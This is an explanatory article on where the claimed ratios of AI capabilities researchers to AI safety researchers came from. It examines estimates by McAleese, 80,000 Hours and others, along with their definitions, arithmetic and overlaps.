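# Where the "hundreds to one" ratio of AI capabilities researchers to safety researchers came from

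## What the ratio compares, and the versions in circulation

AI safety is research aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. People who write and speak about that harm often point out how small the field is compared with the effort to make AI systems more capable. Since 2022, many of them have expressed the difference as a ratio, claiming that there are 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. The figure appears in essays, talks and newspaper columns, usually as a reason to put more people on safety.

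A recent version of the claim gives no ratio. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working to make AI safe could perhaps fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's digest of the column, puts the number at about 373 people working full-time on safety, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That total includes employees who aren't researchers, such as lawyers and salespeople, but leaves out researchers at every other company and university.

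The best-known ratios are older, and they compare other things. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote on Twitter that about ten safety groups had about ten researchers each, against more than 100,000 researchers working on capabilities. In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma". Harris gives the figure of 30 to 1 in The Singju Post's transcript. Leopold Aschenbrenner published an essay later that month with a ratio of about 300 to 1. According to Web Summit's *Godfather of AI*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, told a technology conference in Toronto that 99 very smart people were trying to make AI better for each one working on how to stop it from taking over.

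| Date | Speaker | Figure | Larger side | Smaller side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Benjamin Todd | 100,000+ against 100, which implies 1,000 to 1 | Researchers working on AI capabilities | Researchers at about ten AI safety groups |
| March 2023 | Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin | 30 to 1 | People building AI and doing "gain of function research" on it | People who work on safety |
| March 2023 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | About 300 to 1 | Machine-learning researchers worldwide | Alignment researchers worldwide |
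| 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | 99 to 1 | "Very smart people" trying to make AI better | People trying to stop AI from taking over |

The highest of these figures is 33 times the lowest. The dates are far too close together for growth in either field to explain that, so the speakers either had different groups in mind or disagreed about how big the groups were. Their wording suggests that they had different groups in mind, at least in part. "Gain of function" is a term from virology for altering a pathogen so that it can do something new, and Harris seems to use it for work that gives AI systems new abilities. The people doing that work are a narrower group than Aschenbrenner's, which is everyone who does machine learning research. On the safety side, somebody who studies racial bias in hiring software might well count as a person who "works on safety" in Harris's sense, but not as Hinton's one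 person in a hundred.

Some versions compare researchers inside a single company. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a 2022 overview, lists 100 capabilities researchers and 30 alignment researchers at OpenAI, or about 3 to 1. This is consistent with a worldwide ratio of 300 to 1, because OpenAI had an alignment team and most places that employ machine-learning researchers had none.

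### How the arithmetic works

The ratio is one count divided by another:

ratio = capabilities count ÷ safety count

The ratio divides the number of people making AI more capable by the number making it safe. If the capabilities count is twice the true number, the ratio is twice the true ratio. If the safety count is also half the true number, the ratio is four times the true ratio. Errors can also cancel. If both counts are three times the true numbers, the ratio is still correct, so a plausible ratio is not evidence that either count is accurate.

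Uncertainty multiplies in the same way. Suppose someone is confident that there are between 200 and 600 safety researchers and between 20,000 and 100,000 capabilities researchers. The ratio could then be anywhere from about 33 to 1 (20,000 divided by 600) to 500 to 1 (100,000 divided by 200). These ranges are made up and fairly narrow, but a threefold uncertainty and a fivefold one still combine into a fifteenfold one.

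Adding a few people also changes the ratio much more on the safety side than on the capabilities side. Todd and Aschenbrenner both put about 100,000 people on the capabilities side. Todd compared them with 100 safety researchers and Aschenbrenner with 300, and that difference of 200 people accounts for the whole gap between 1,000 to 1 and roughly 300 to 1. Adding 200 people to the capabilities side would have changed either ratio by 0.2 percent.

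### Who counts as a researcher

A safety researcher, in the broad sense, is someone who works to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. "Researcher" usually includes engineers and analysts as well as scientists. Counts differ in how severe a risk must be, with some including only work on risks to humanity's survival and others including work on misuse by criminals or the security of AI systems. Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend. The smaller number in Aschenbrenner's ratio refers to alignment researchers, though people who repeat the ratio often say "safety researchers" instead.

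Technical safety research means machine-learning, mathematical or conceptual work on making AI systems safe. Non-technical work covers policy, strategy and advocacy. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people do technical work and 500 do non-technical work. Including the second group nearly doubles the safety count and so nearly halves any ratio based on it. A fair comparison would then also need to include people in similar non-technical roles on the capabilities side, such as AI companies' lobbyists and strategists, whom a count of capabilities researchers leaves out.

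McAleese's numbers are full-time equivalents (FTEs), which measure the amount of work, not the number of people. Two people who each spend half the week on safety make one FTE. A headcount of the same people is always at least as large. Dividing a headcount of capabilities researchers by an FTE count of safety researchers therefore makes the ratio too high, because part-timers count in full among the capabilities researchers but only as fractions among the safety researchers.

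"Capabilities researcher" is the looser of the two terms. It can mean everyone who does machine learning research, including a doctoral student who trains a model to spot crop disease in photographs. It can also mean only the people who advance the state of the art, many of whom work at a handful of companies. The broad meaning is defensible because the student does make an AI system more capable, but her work has little to do with the systems that safety researchers worry about.

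Even with the definitions fixed, some people are hard to place. One example is an engineer at an AI company who trains a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making nerve gas. She collects such requests, asks people to rate the chatbot's answers, and uses the ratings to adjust the model until it refuses more reliably. This technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also makes a chatbot better at following ordinary instructions and completing tasks, which is most of what customers pay for. The forum post *Alignment and capabilities* gives RLHF as an example of a method that began as an alignment strategy and then seems to have improved capabilities significantly, though only as a loose impression.

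McAleese would probably count her as a safety researcher. According to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the largest share of technical safety staff work on empirical topics such as alignment of language models, robustness and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a chatbot to break its own rules. Someone who counts everybody in machine learning as a capabilities researcher would include her too, and if they then divided by McAleese's number, she would be counted on both sides of the ratio. A strict counter, who counts only work on human extinction as safety and only advances in the state of the art as capabilities, might leave her out altogether.

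A few hundred such engineers hardly change the worldwide capabilities count, but they could double the safety count. Within one company, they can noticeably change both counts. If half of the 30 alignment researchers listed at OpenAI in 2022 had been doing work like hers, and a stricter counter classed those 15 as capabilities researchers, the ratio there would rise from about 3 to 1 to nearly 8 to 1.

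People in the field don't treat the two kinds of work as opposites either. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals, and about 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities. Most of the respondents didn't work for the big companies, so one might have expected them to separate the two more strictly.

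The same difficulty came up in November 2026, when several researchers proposed slowing AI progress by limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities. Such a limit requires defining which computing counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count any computing that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety, but they concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. Under their rule, the engineer's training runs would probably count as capabilities work. If she built a separate program to detect harmful requests, that work would fall under "safeguard classifiers", which they list as a separate category.

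Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy for any perfect classification. They would rather label harmless work as capabilities than let real capabilities work escape the limit, since companies would have a strong incentive to relabel what they do. That caution is sensible for a regulator, but in a headcount it would move every doubtful person from the safety side to the capabilities side, raising the ratio by increasing its numerator and reducing its denominator.

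### People, money and papers

Ratios of money often appear alongside ratios of people. Olson's column moves within a few lines from the number of safety staff to the investment in their roles, which she compares to a rounding error beside the money spent on making the systems more powerful. Harris has used both kinds of ratio. According to Shortform's *AI Expert Warns*, a summary of his April 2026 appearance on the podcast *Modern Wisdom*, $2,000 now goes into making AI more powerful for every dollar that goes into making it safe. Harris credits that figure to the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

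The ratios of 30 to 1 in 2023 and 2,000 to 1 in 2026 do not show a trend. A ratio of money includes everything the money buys, and in AI much of it buys chips, data centres and electricity. If a company has ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, and each capabilities researcher uses fifty times as much computing power as each safety researcher, its ratio is 10 to 1 in people and 500 to 1 in spending on computing.

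Dean and Larsen want companies to publish a ratio showing how they divide their computing power. In their worked example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and development and 4% for other research and development, with most of the rest going to customers. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real company. Even a real disclosure of this kind wouldn't show how many people worked on each type of research.

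Papers are the easiest thing to count, but probably the worst guide to how many people do the work. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. He used a language model to estimate the probability that each title was about safety, and counted it as a safety title if the probability rounded up to one. The share of safety titles rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety.

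Finke acknowledged that the link between the share of publications and what it was meant to measure is dubious. A short blog post counts for as much as a year-long project. Readers added that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate site, which the search seems to have missed, and that the companies rarely publish the work that improves their best models. This last problem is the most serious one for estimating the number of researchers from the number of papers. A company that publishes its safety research but keeps its capabilities research secret could have nine in ten of its researchers on capabilities while half of its papers are about safety.

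### Why anyone wanted a safety count

Much of the early counting came from people who give career advice. Organisations such as 80,000 Hours hold that an extra person does more good on a neglected problem, meaning one that few others work on, because the first people to arrive take the most useful tasks. If the benefit of an extra person is inversely proportional to the number already there, the 301st safety researcher does about ten times as much good as the 3,001st would.

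That argument needs only the safety count. The 100,000 people on the other side make the 300 look few, but they don't enter into the calculation. The borderline engineer complicates this count too. *Alignment and capabilities* raises the possibility that alignment is less neglected than it appears, because aligned systems are more useful and AI companies want them anyway. If so, some people doing alignment work have job titles that would keep them off a list of safety researchers.

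## Stephen McAleese's count of 300 technical safety researchers

Aschenbrenner's figure of 300 alignment researchers matches one that Stephen McAleese had published six months earlier. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, McAleese counted researchers one organisation at a time and concluded that about 300 people did technical safety research full-time and another 100 did non-technical work. Unlike most figures in circulation, his count came with a table that readers could check, and several did.

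### Earlier estimates

McAleese started from earlier estimates. Vox had put the number of full-time technical safety researchers at about 50 in 2020, and a presentation had put it below 100 in 2021. He doesn't explain how anyone arrived at these two figures. For 2022, he found one forum post that gave 100 to 200 and another that gave about 150. He also listed Todd's estimate of 100 and an 80,000 Hours estimate of 300, which included non-technical work.

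The estimate of 100 to 200 comes from *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, a forum post by tlevin (2022) that used the figure to persuade young effective altruists to try the work. The estimate, explained in a footnote, was built from four other numbers, none of which was a count of technical safety researchers in 2022. Two were estimates of fewer than 100 people in 2017 and around 50 in 2018. The third was the 430 people in a survey of effective altruists who worked on AI, which included people in governance. The fourth was the nearly 100 facilitators of a Cambridge course on AI safety, most of whom didn't do technical safety research.

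A commenter called Gavin thought 100 to 200 was a serious undercount, because his own list, two years old and incomplete, had come to 300. Another commenter, tlevin, replied that Gavin had counted 40 people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose research staff page showed nine, and 34 at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, whose safety research group had four members. Gavin conceded that his numbers were out of date. He had included FHI's research scholars because he expected the programme to grow, and people had told him that MIRI employed more researchers than its website showed. A third commenter pointed out that about half of Gavin's 300 worked on strategy and policy rather than technical research.

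Gavin then made two new guesses for 2022, of 600 people working seriously on at least one alignment project and of 350 full-time equivalents (FTEs). The 100 to 200 that tlevin had given was also in FTEs, so their figures still differed by at least 150 FTEs.

The early estimates make little sense as a series. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* quotes an 80,000 Hours estimate of "fewer than 100 people" in 2017, and the presentation repeated that ceiling for 2021. The figure of about 50 appears for both 2018 and 2020. If all of these were right, the field hardly grew for four years. It seems more likely that people were repeating each other's rough guesses.

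### How McAleese counted

McAleese counted people working to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He left out work on biased algorithms and self-driving cars. His count is in full-time equivalents (FTEs).

McAleese listed every organisation he knew of that did technical safety research. For each one he estimated the number of full-time researchers, preferably from a web page that named them all, and otherwise by asking people who worked there. Where neither was enough, he collected publications automatically and counted the different authors. As a last resort, he used LinkedIn's staff numbers. He gave each estimate a lower and an upper bound, noted how confident he was, and added up the figures.

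DeepMind tagged its own safety papers, but OpenAI's had to be sorted by hand, which took some judgement. Under the instructions for his *ai safety scraping scripts*, the user marks each OpenAI paper as a safety paper or not. Counting authors also gives only a rough estimate of FTEs, because an engineer who helped with one safety paper and spent the rest of the year on products counts as much as a colleague who worked only on safety.

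| Organisation or group | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| "Other" (people from the Alignment Forum) | 80 | 15–150 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | 25 | 5–50 |
| DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 |
| Redwood Research | 12 | 10–20 |
| Six organisations with 10 each, including MIRI and FHI | 60 | 30–114 |
| Ten smaller groups | 45 | 24–74 |
| **Technical total** | **277** | **99–558** |

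The largest row, "Other", makes up 29% of the technical total. It covers 80 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers share work on alignment, and who didn't belong to any other row. They were independent researchers, doctoral or master's students, or trainees on short research programmes.

It's hard to know how many of the 80 worked full-time. McAleese fitted a curve to the number of posts per author on the forum. According to the curve, about 80 people had posted once in the previous six months, 16 had posted twice and six had posted three times. Someone who posted once in six months could be a full-time researcher with a slow project or a student writing in their spare time. He looked up each author by hand, which would have identified some of the part-timers, but his range of 15 to 150 suggests that he had limited confidence in the result.

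The range for the whole table, 99 to 558, comes from adding up the lower bounds and adding up the upper bounds. That is correct only if McAleese erred in the same direction in every row. If the errors were unrelated, many would cancel out, and the range would shrink to roughly 200 to 375. The right range is probably between these two, because a stricter definition of safety research would lower every row, while a miscount at Redwood is unrelated to a miscount at DeepMind. With 100,000 capabilities researchers, the full range gives ratios from about 180 to 1 up to about 1,000 to 1.

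*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* allows a partial check of McAleese's estimates. It lists 30 alignment researchers at OpenAI, where he estimates 20, and 20 to 25 full-time equivalents on DeepMind's two alignment teams, where he also estimates 20. Both figures are well within his ranges.

McAleese's non-technical table has 13 rows and totals 86 people, with a range of 41 to 203. He was less sure of this estimate, partly because non-technical work is harder to define and partly because he had spent less time on it. He estimated that OpenAI and DeepMind had 10 policy staff each, with a range of 1 to 20 for each company.

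### From 277 to "about 300"

In the summary of his post, McAleese rounded 277 up to "about 300", 86 to 100 and the total of 363 to 400. This added 37 people to the total, more than he had counted at any single organisation. He justified this by saying that he had probably missed some organisations. Benjamin Todd commented in October 2022 that he had also settled on 300 technical researchers, though he thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. The following January, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), written for 80,000 Hours, also estimated a total of 400.

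Later in the same post, though, McAleese wrote that "to be conservative" the right order of magnitude was around 100. To the nearest power of ten, 277 does round down to 100, but his total of 363 would round up to 1,000, because the dividing line is about 316. Someone using this post could have divided 100,000 by 300 to get 333 to 1, or by 100 to get 1,000 to 1, and cited McAleese accurately in either case.

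### Corrections from readers

The table changed a good deal after publication. Many of the early complaints were about policy centres. A commenter called Mauricio argued that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a national security think tank in Washington, didn't focus on AI safety, and that only a few of its researchers belonged in the count. McAleese had entered 10. He rechecked and found a core group of about five, with another 20 to 30 people around them. He also noted that about half of CSET's publications that year concerned AI governance, and kept his figure at 10. Mauricio replied that he had it "on good word" that the number was well under 10.

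Mauricio had more success with the non-technical count. McAleese deleted two organisations that had no full-time researchers, which removed 15 people. He also cut his figures for the research group Epoch from 10 to four and for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge from 10 to five, then to four. But other readers named people he had missed, such as an eight-person team at the think tank Rethink Priorities, and he doubled his figures for policy staff at OpenAI and DeepMind. The non-technical total fell from 93 to 86, while Mauricio had calculated that it should fall to about 55.

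McAleese's first version counted some technical researchers twice, because it had a row for Alignment Forum authors as well as rows for the organisations that employed many of them. Thomas Kwa, another commenter, checked eight of the forum's top authors that year and found that four or five already appeared under an employer, for instance Paul Christiano at the Alignment Research Center and Eliezer Yudkowsky at MIRI. McAleese then researched every forum author from the previous six months and replaced the forum row with the 80 people in "Other". He also dropped his entries for Google Brain and Meta because he had very little information about either.

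McAleese's estimate for CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, depended heavily on who counted as a researcher. He first put the number at 30. One reader estimated about six, arguing that only two or three of the centre's research fellows did anything recognisable as alignment research. McAleese went back to the staff list on the website, which the reader had also used, and found eight researchers and fellows, 21 graduate students and 11 interns, for a total of 40. He doubted that all of them worked there full-time and settled on 25.

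The table can't have totalled 277 when the post was first published, because McAleese added two university groups, with five researchers between them, in February 2023. The original headline estimate may have been lower too, since one early reader gave it as around 200.

### The 2025 update

McAleese repeated the count in September 2025 and estimated 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, or 1,100 in total. He listed 70 organisations for the technical side. The first version had 620 FTEs at those still active, and what appears to be a corrected version has 604. A reader had noticed that Apart Research was in the table twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other.

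His method was similar, with some help from AI. He found organisations through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up its findings, and Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS shared a list of his own. McAleese then looked at each organisation's website, team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and made what he called an intuitive guess at the number of FTEs. The newer figures are no more exact than the old ones, though they look it because he published no ranges this time.

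The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that didn't exist in 2022, was the largest technical employer on the list, with 50 FTEs. Anthropic's count had grown from 15 to 40 and Google DeepMind's from 20 to 30, while OpenAI's had fallen from 20 to 15.

In 2022 McAleese had fitted a curve with growth of 28% a year and predicted 1,000 technical researchers by 2028 or, more cautiously in his conclusion, by 2030. The curve gave 484 for 2025. His new count was 25% higher, which is a decent result for a three-year forecast, but the two counts aren't quite comparable because the 2022 total included 80 people in "Other" and the 2025 list has no such row. Without them, the 2022 table had 197 researchers at named organisations and university groups, so on that basis the field had tripled.

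Some of that growth comes from a more thorough search. The new list includes 20 FTEs at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which opened in 2018, and five at the research collective EleutherAI, which dates from 2020. Both groups existed before the 2022 table but were missing from it. The scope also widened to include research on misuse, as well as misalignment, and companies that protect AI systems against attack.

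One commenter inferred from the omissions that McAleese's current count was probably 50 to 100% too low. His new graph showed more than 100 technical safety researchers in 2016, while his old graph had shown fewer than 50 for the same year, which suggested to the commenter that each count missed people whom a later one would find. McAleese agreed that he had added organisations, but much of the increase came from a change in method. In 2022 he had assumed that each organisation grew steadily from nothing to its current size. In 2025 he assumed that each had always had its current staff, so the new graph includes 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year the company was founded.

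That assumption also makes the new curve's growth rate, 21% a year, too low, because it puts too many people in the early years. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 people then, and McAleese accepted that his figure of about 50 was too high. Technical safety research grew by about 30% a year, based on his two totals of 277 and 604.

Another reader compared the 21% growth figure for safety with OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and with the number of machine-learning papers, which had doubled roughly every two years. He estimated that capabilities research was growing by 30 to 40% a year, faster than safety research. But if safety also grew by about 30%, the gap is small or absent, and these figures don't show whether the ratio was rising.

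The non-technical count went from 86 to 500, nearly six times as many. By a cruder measure, the number of researchers listing "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar also rose, from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 by 2025. But this category had also changed. The 2022 table was meant to cover researchers, while the 2025 list includes about 80 FTEs at advocacy groups such as Pause AI, as well as 50 at the European AI Office, a regulator. The 1,100 is therefore a count of people working on AI safety in a wide sense, not just safety researchers.

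Policy centres were again a problem for the count. McAleese now counted 20 FTEs at CSET and 25 at the Leverhulme Centre. A Leverhulme staff member wrote that the centre covered a broad range of ethics and humanities topics, and that perhaps a quarter of the 25 worked on the governance of very advanced AI. McAleese said he could lower the figure.

### People the list leaves out

A researcher at CHAI made the most serious criticism of the update. He thought McAleese had counted people at self-described AI safety organisations and so missed a great deal of safety work done elsewhere, especially at universities. He thought Chinese groups in particular were missing. Some employees of safety organisations do other work, which would inflate the count, but he expected the omissions to outweigh this. He thought the count was too low even for CHAI, which was on the list: McAleese had 10 FTEs there,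 and he put the number at 18.

McAleese agreed with the main point. He gave the example of someone who thinks of herself as a language-model researcher and divides her time between ordinary performance tests and new alignment methods. His count leaves her out. He said he might add an "other" category for such people.

In early 2024, in a reply on the page *what happened to the only 400 people work in ai safety*, he had already suggested applying his annual growth rate of 28% to all 400 people, which gives about 580 after a year and a half. He added that the true number could be much higher, because academic safety research had probably grown faster than the new organisations that effective altruists had founded.

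The number of missing academics is very hard to estimate. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* models the work of academics in neighbouring areas and concludes that they contribute at least as much, to within an order of magnitude, as effective altruists' own efforts. It expresses high confidence that the contribution is notable and low confidence in the particular estimates, which seems fair. A mathematician who proves something useful about neural networks may help safety without intending to, but a count of people whose work *aims* to reduce severe risks probably shouldn't include her. The CHAI researcher's case is stronger, because he was also talking about academics who work on safety more or less full-time but don't use the label.

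McAleese's count may miss more people at the big AI companies. His 2025 list has 85 technical FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and another 20 non-technical ones at OpenAI and DeepMind. One reader was surprised that the numbers were so small, and another thought that DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. Mentat's digest of Olson's column includes a figure from March 2026 of 373 full-time safety staff at those three companies and xAI, more than three times McAleese's 105. Most of the difference probably comes from a broader definition of safety work that includes the borderline engineers, since six months of hiring can't account for that much. Replacing McAleese's 105 with the 373 would raise his total of 1,100 by about a quarter.

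The highest figure comes from 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an undated page that estimates that "only a few thousand people" are focused on the most important challenges from AI. Those challenges include the danger that a small group uses AI to take power over everyone else, so the estimate includes people McAleese would not have looked for in 2022. It is many times his 277, but most of the people in it may not be doing technical safety research.

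## The 80,000 Hours estimates of 300 and 400 people

Less than three months after McAleese published his count, 80,000 Hours arrived at the same total of 400. Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast interview with Todd from May 2026, describes 80,000 Hours as a non-profit career strategy organisation. It is named after the number of hours in a typical career. Its long "problem profiles" rate the world's problems by how large, solvable and neglected they are, and for years it has ranked AI at or near the top.

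People repeat the numbers from 80,000 Hours partly because it writes for newcomers. Its 2022 profile on AI was meant for people who knew the website but not effective altruism, the movement behind it, which tries to work out how to do the most good. A journalist or speaker who wanted one figure for the size of the field could find it in a single sentence of the summary, but the definitions and the error range were in a footnote.

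### The first estimate of 300

In August 2022, Hilton, a research analyst at 80,000 Hours, estimated in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* that around 300 people worldwide worked directly on reducing the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. About two-thirds of them did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, policy or advocacy. Hilton spent three or four hours on the estimate and thought there was a 90% chance that the true number was between 100 and 1,500.

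Readers thought 300 was surprisingly low. One asked how so few people could be working on the problem after effective altruists had promoted it for most of a decade. Hilton replied that he was being strict. He hadn't counted the time he spent writing the profile, or people still training for a career in AI safety. He had also left out work on AI ethics and on less severe risks.

He expected nearly everyone who met this definition to be an effective altruist, because effective altruists had probably started most of the self-described AI safety organisations. He may well have been right about the organisations, but that reasoning makes it easy to overlook university researchers who work on the same problem and have never heard of effective altruism.

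### The revision to 400

On 19 December 2022, 80,000 Hours raised its estimate from 300 to 400 people, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000, and put the technical share at about three quarters. In a forum post the following month, Hilton said he hoped 400 was a better estimate, and that it didn't represent a notable change in the number of researchers. The increase of a third in four months could therefore reflect a revised estimate rather than growth in the field.

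The whole increase was in technical research. Two-thirds of the 300 people were technical, as were three quarters of the 400, so the estimate of technical researchers rose from 200 to 300 while the estimate of others stayed at 100. With 100,000 capabilities researchers, Hilton's revision alone would have lowered the ratio of capabilities researchers to technical safety researchers from 500 to 1 to about 333 to 1.

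He made three estimates for the new figure, all in full-time equivalents. One used the AI Watch database, one adapted an earlier estimate by Gavin Leech, and one adapted McAleese's table.

| Starting point | Technical (90% interval) | Governance and strategy (90% interval) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 |
| Leech | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 |
| McAleese | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 |
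| **Geometric mean** | **312** | **107** | **419** |

Hilton combined them with a geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product:

technical = ∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312

governance and strategy = ∛(151 × 100 × 81) ≈ 107

The sum is 419, or about 400. A geometric mean gives less weight to unusually high numbers than an ordinary average does. The ordinary averages would have been 348 and 111, or about 458 in total.

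McAleese's total before rounding was 363, so the two figures of 400 were really 56 people apart.

### AI Watch

AI Watch is a public database of people and organisations in AI safety. Issa Rice began building it in October 2017, with funding from Vipul Naik, and had no firm criteria for who belonged in it. He looked for people who had published something original about AI safety, such as an academic paper, a blog post, a Facebook post or a substantial comment on a post. He also added office managers at safety organisations, though he wasn't sure this was ideal.

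For organisations that worked on several global risks or were trying to build human-level AI, Rice tried to list only the people who worked on safety. If he couldn't tell who they were, he listed everybody. He also often couldn't find out when people had started or left a job, so the database could include people who had moved on.

Leech found 778 names in the raw list when he wrote *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* in 2020, but many of those people were inactive or working on other risks. Hilton instead looked at how many staff the database listed for each organisation in total, how many it listed for 2022 and how many were researchers, then judged how many full-time equivalents worked directly on existential risk from AI. He warned that the result could be too low if organisations were missing, or too high if people appeared twice.

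The estimate of 151 people in governance and strategy is nearly double the figure in McAleese's table. Rice's rule about listing everybody may explain the difference, because organisations that study several global risks tend to employ many policy and strategy staff.

Hilton's August estimate, which also drew on the AI Watch database, implied about 200 people in technical research, and his new figure from the database was 196. The rise to 300 therefore came from averaging in Leech's and McAleese's estimates.

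### Leech and the academics

Leech's estimate is so much higher because it includes academics who don't work at any safety organisation. He is the Gavin who disputed tlevin's estimate. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, he argued that effective altruists had been ignoring relevant work in ordinary computer science departments, such as research on making AI systems more transparent or harder to break.

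Leech first estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. He then needed the share of their work that was relevant to controlling very advanced AI, and proposed this formula:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of academic AI work that improves capabilities, and S is the share that makes existing systems safer. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also makes existing systems safer. SL is the fraction of work on the safety of existing systems that also helps with the long-term problem.

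Leech admitted that none of these four values was obvious. With made-up values of 90% for C, 2% for S, and 5% for both CS and SL, the relevant share is 0.325%, or about 290 of 90,000 academics. If SL is 10% instead, the answer is about 585. Because the pool is so large, raising one guess by five percentage points can add more people than McAleese found in all of technical safety research.

Leech was trying to measure how much academics contributed, so he also assumed that their work was worth 80% less per unit than work aimed directly at the problem. Some readers thought that even this was too generous. A commenter called Buck thought there was about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right, and argued that alignment probably needs focused attention from people who are trying to solve it. Another commenter pointed out that nobody would call animal welfare well staffed just because a huge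 number of academics study animals.

Hilton changed Leech's proportions to fit his own definition, which excluded indirect work, and added an estimate for academics outside computer science. He still got 580 technical researchers, with an upper limit nearly 15 times the lower one. Including this estimate raised the published total to 419 people from the roughly 340 that the geometric means of the other two, 229 and 111, would have given.

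A reader of the forum post objected to counting people who work "directly" on existential risk. The reader argued that many other researchers do technically indistinguishable work, and that there is little agreement about which work reduces the risk most. More AI researchers were independently becoming concerned about powerful AI, and the reader worried that such a count would signal to them that they didn't belong. This criticism of the definition is fair, because two people could be running the same experiment and Hilton might count only the one at a safety organisation.

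Leech's pool of 84,000 to 103,000 academics is about the size of the usual count of capabilities researchers, and probably includes many of the same people.

### Why the two totals of 400 aren't independent

For the remaining estimate, Hilton made only minor changes to how McAleese had categorised organisations. His counts of 267 technical and 81 governance staff are each within ten of McAleese's 277 and 86. Anyone who cites both McAleese and 80,000 Hours for a total of 400 is therefore partly citing McAleese twice.

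The 80,000 Hours estimate depends only partly on McAleese's. If he had found half as many people, the 80,000 Hours total would have been about 333 instead of 419, a fall of about a fifth. Without his table, it would have been about 460. Still, the match between the two totals is much weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

All three estimates also start largely from the same well-known organisations, and Leech's staff numbers for some of them were out of date, as he had conceded to tlevin six months earlier. Hilton doesn't mention correcting them. Averaging the estimates can't remove errors they share. The upper end of the 90% interval was 15 times the lower end in August but five times by December, which may be too narrow for estimates that have so much in common.

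### The 800 people in complementary roles

80,000 Hours also estimated that around 800 people worked in complementary roles, and did not count them in the 400. The profile used that term for many kinds of jobs, including journalism and earning money to donate, but the 800 covers only support staff at safety organisations. Hilton calculated the ratio of researchers to all staff at each organisation for which AI Watch had enough data, then used the average to estimate the total number of support staff.

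The estimate had a mean of 770 and a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357, which is so wide that the estimate is almost useless. Even a precise figure wouldn't belong in a ratio of researchers, because the usual capabilities counts leave out support staff too. Adding the rounded figure of 800 to the safety side alone would turn 250 to 1 into about 83 to 1.

### Two days of work

Hilton spent about two days on the revised estimate for 80,000 Hours. He didn't think more time would improve it enough to change anyone's decisions. A field of 400 people is about as neglected as a field of 300, and much of the uncertainty was about who should count, which better data wouldn't settle.

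That seems right for career advice, but quoting a ratio requires more precision. If there are 100,000 capabilities researchers, Hilton's interval of 200 to 1,000 people gives a ratio between 100 to 1 and 500 to 1.

### From 400 to "a few thousand"

80,000 Hours has since replaced the profile with *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, which Fenwick and Qureshi first published in July 2025. It concentrates on the danger that AI systems will seek power for themselves. Qureshi (2025) announced it in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*. Both the new profile and a broader article from February 2026 now put the number of people at "a few thousand".

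| Date | Number | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 300 | People working directly on reducing the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe |
| December 2022 | 400 | The same group |
| 2025 profile | "A few thousand" | People working on major AI risks |
| February 2026 | "A few thousand" | People focusing on the most important risks from AGI |
| 2026 career guide | Around 1,000 | People researching AI alignment and control |

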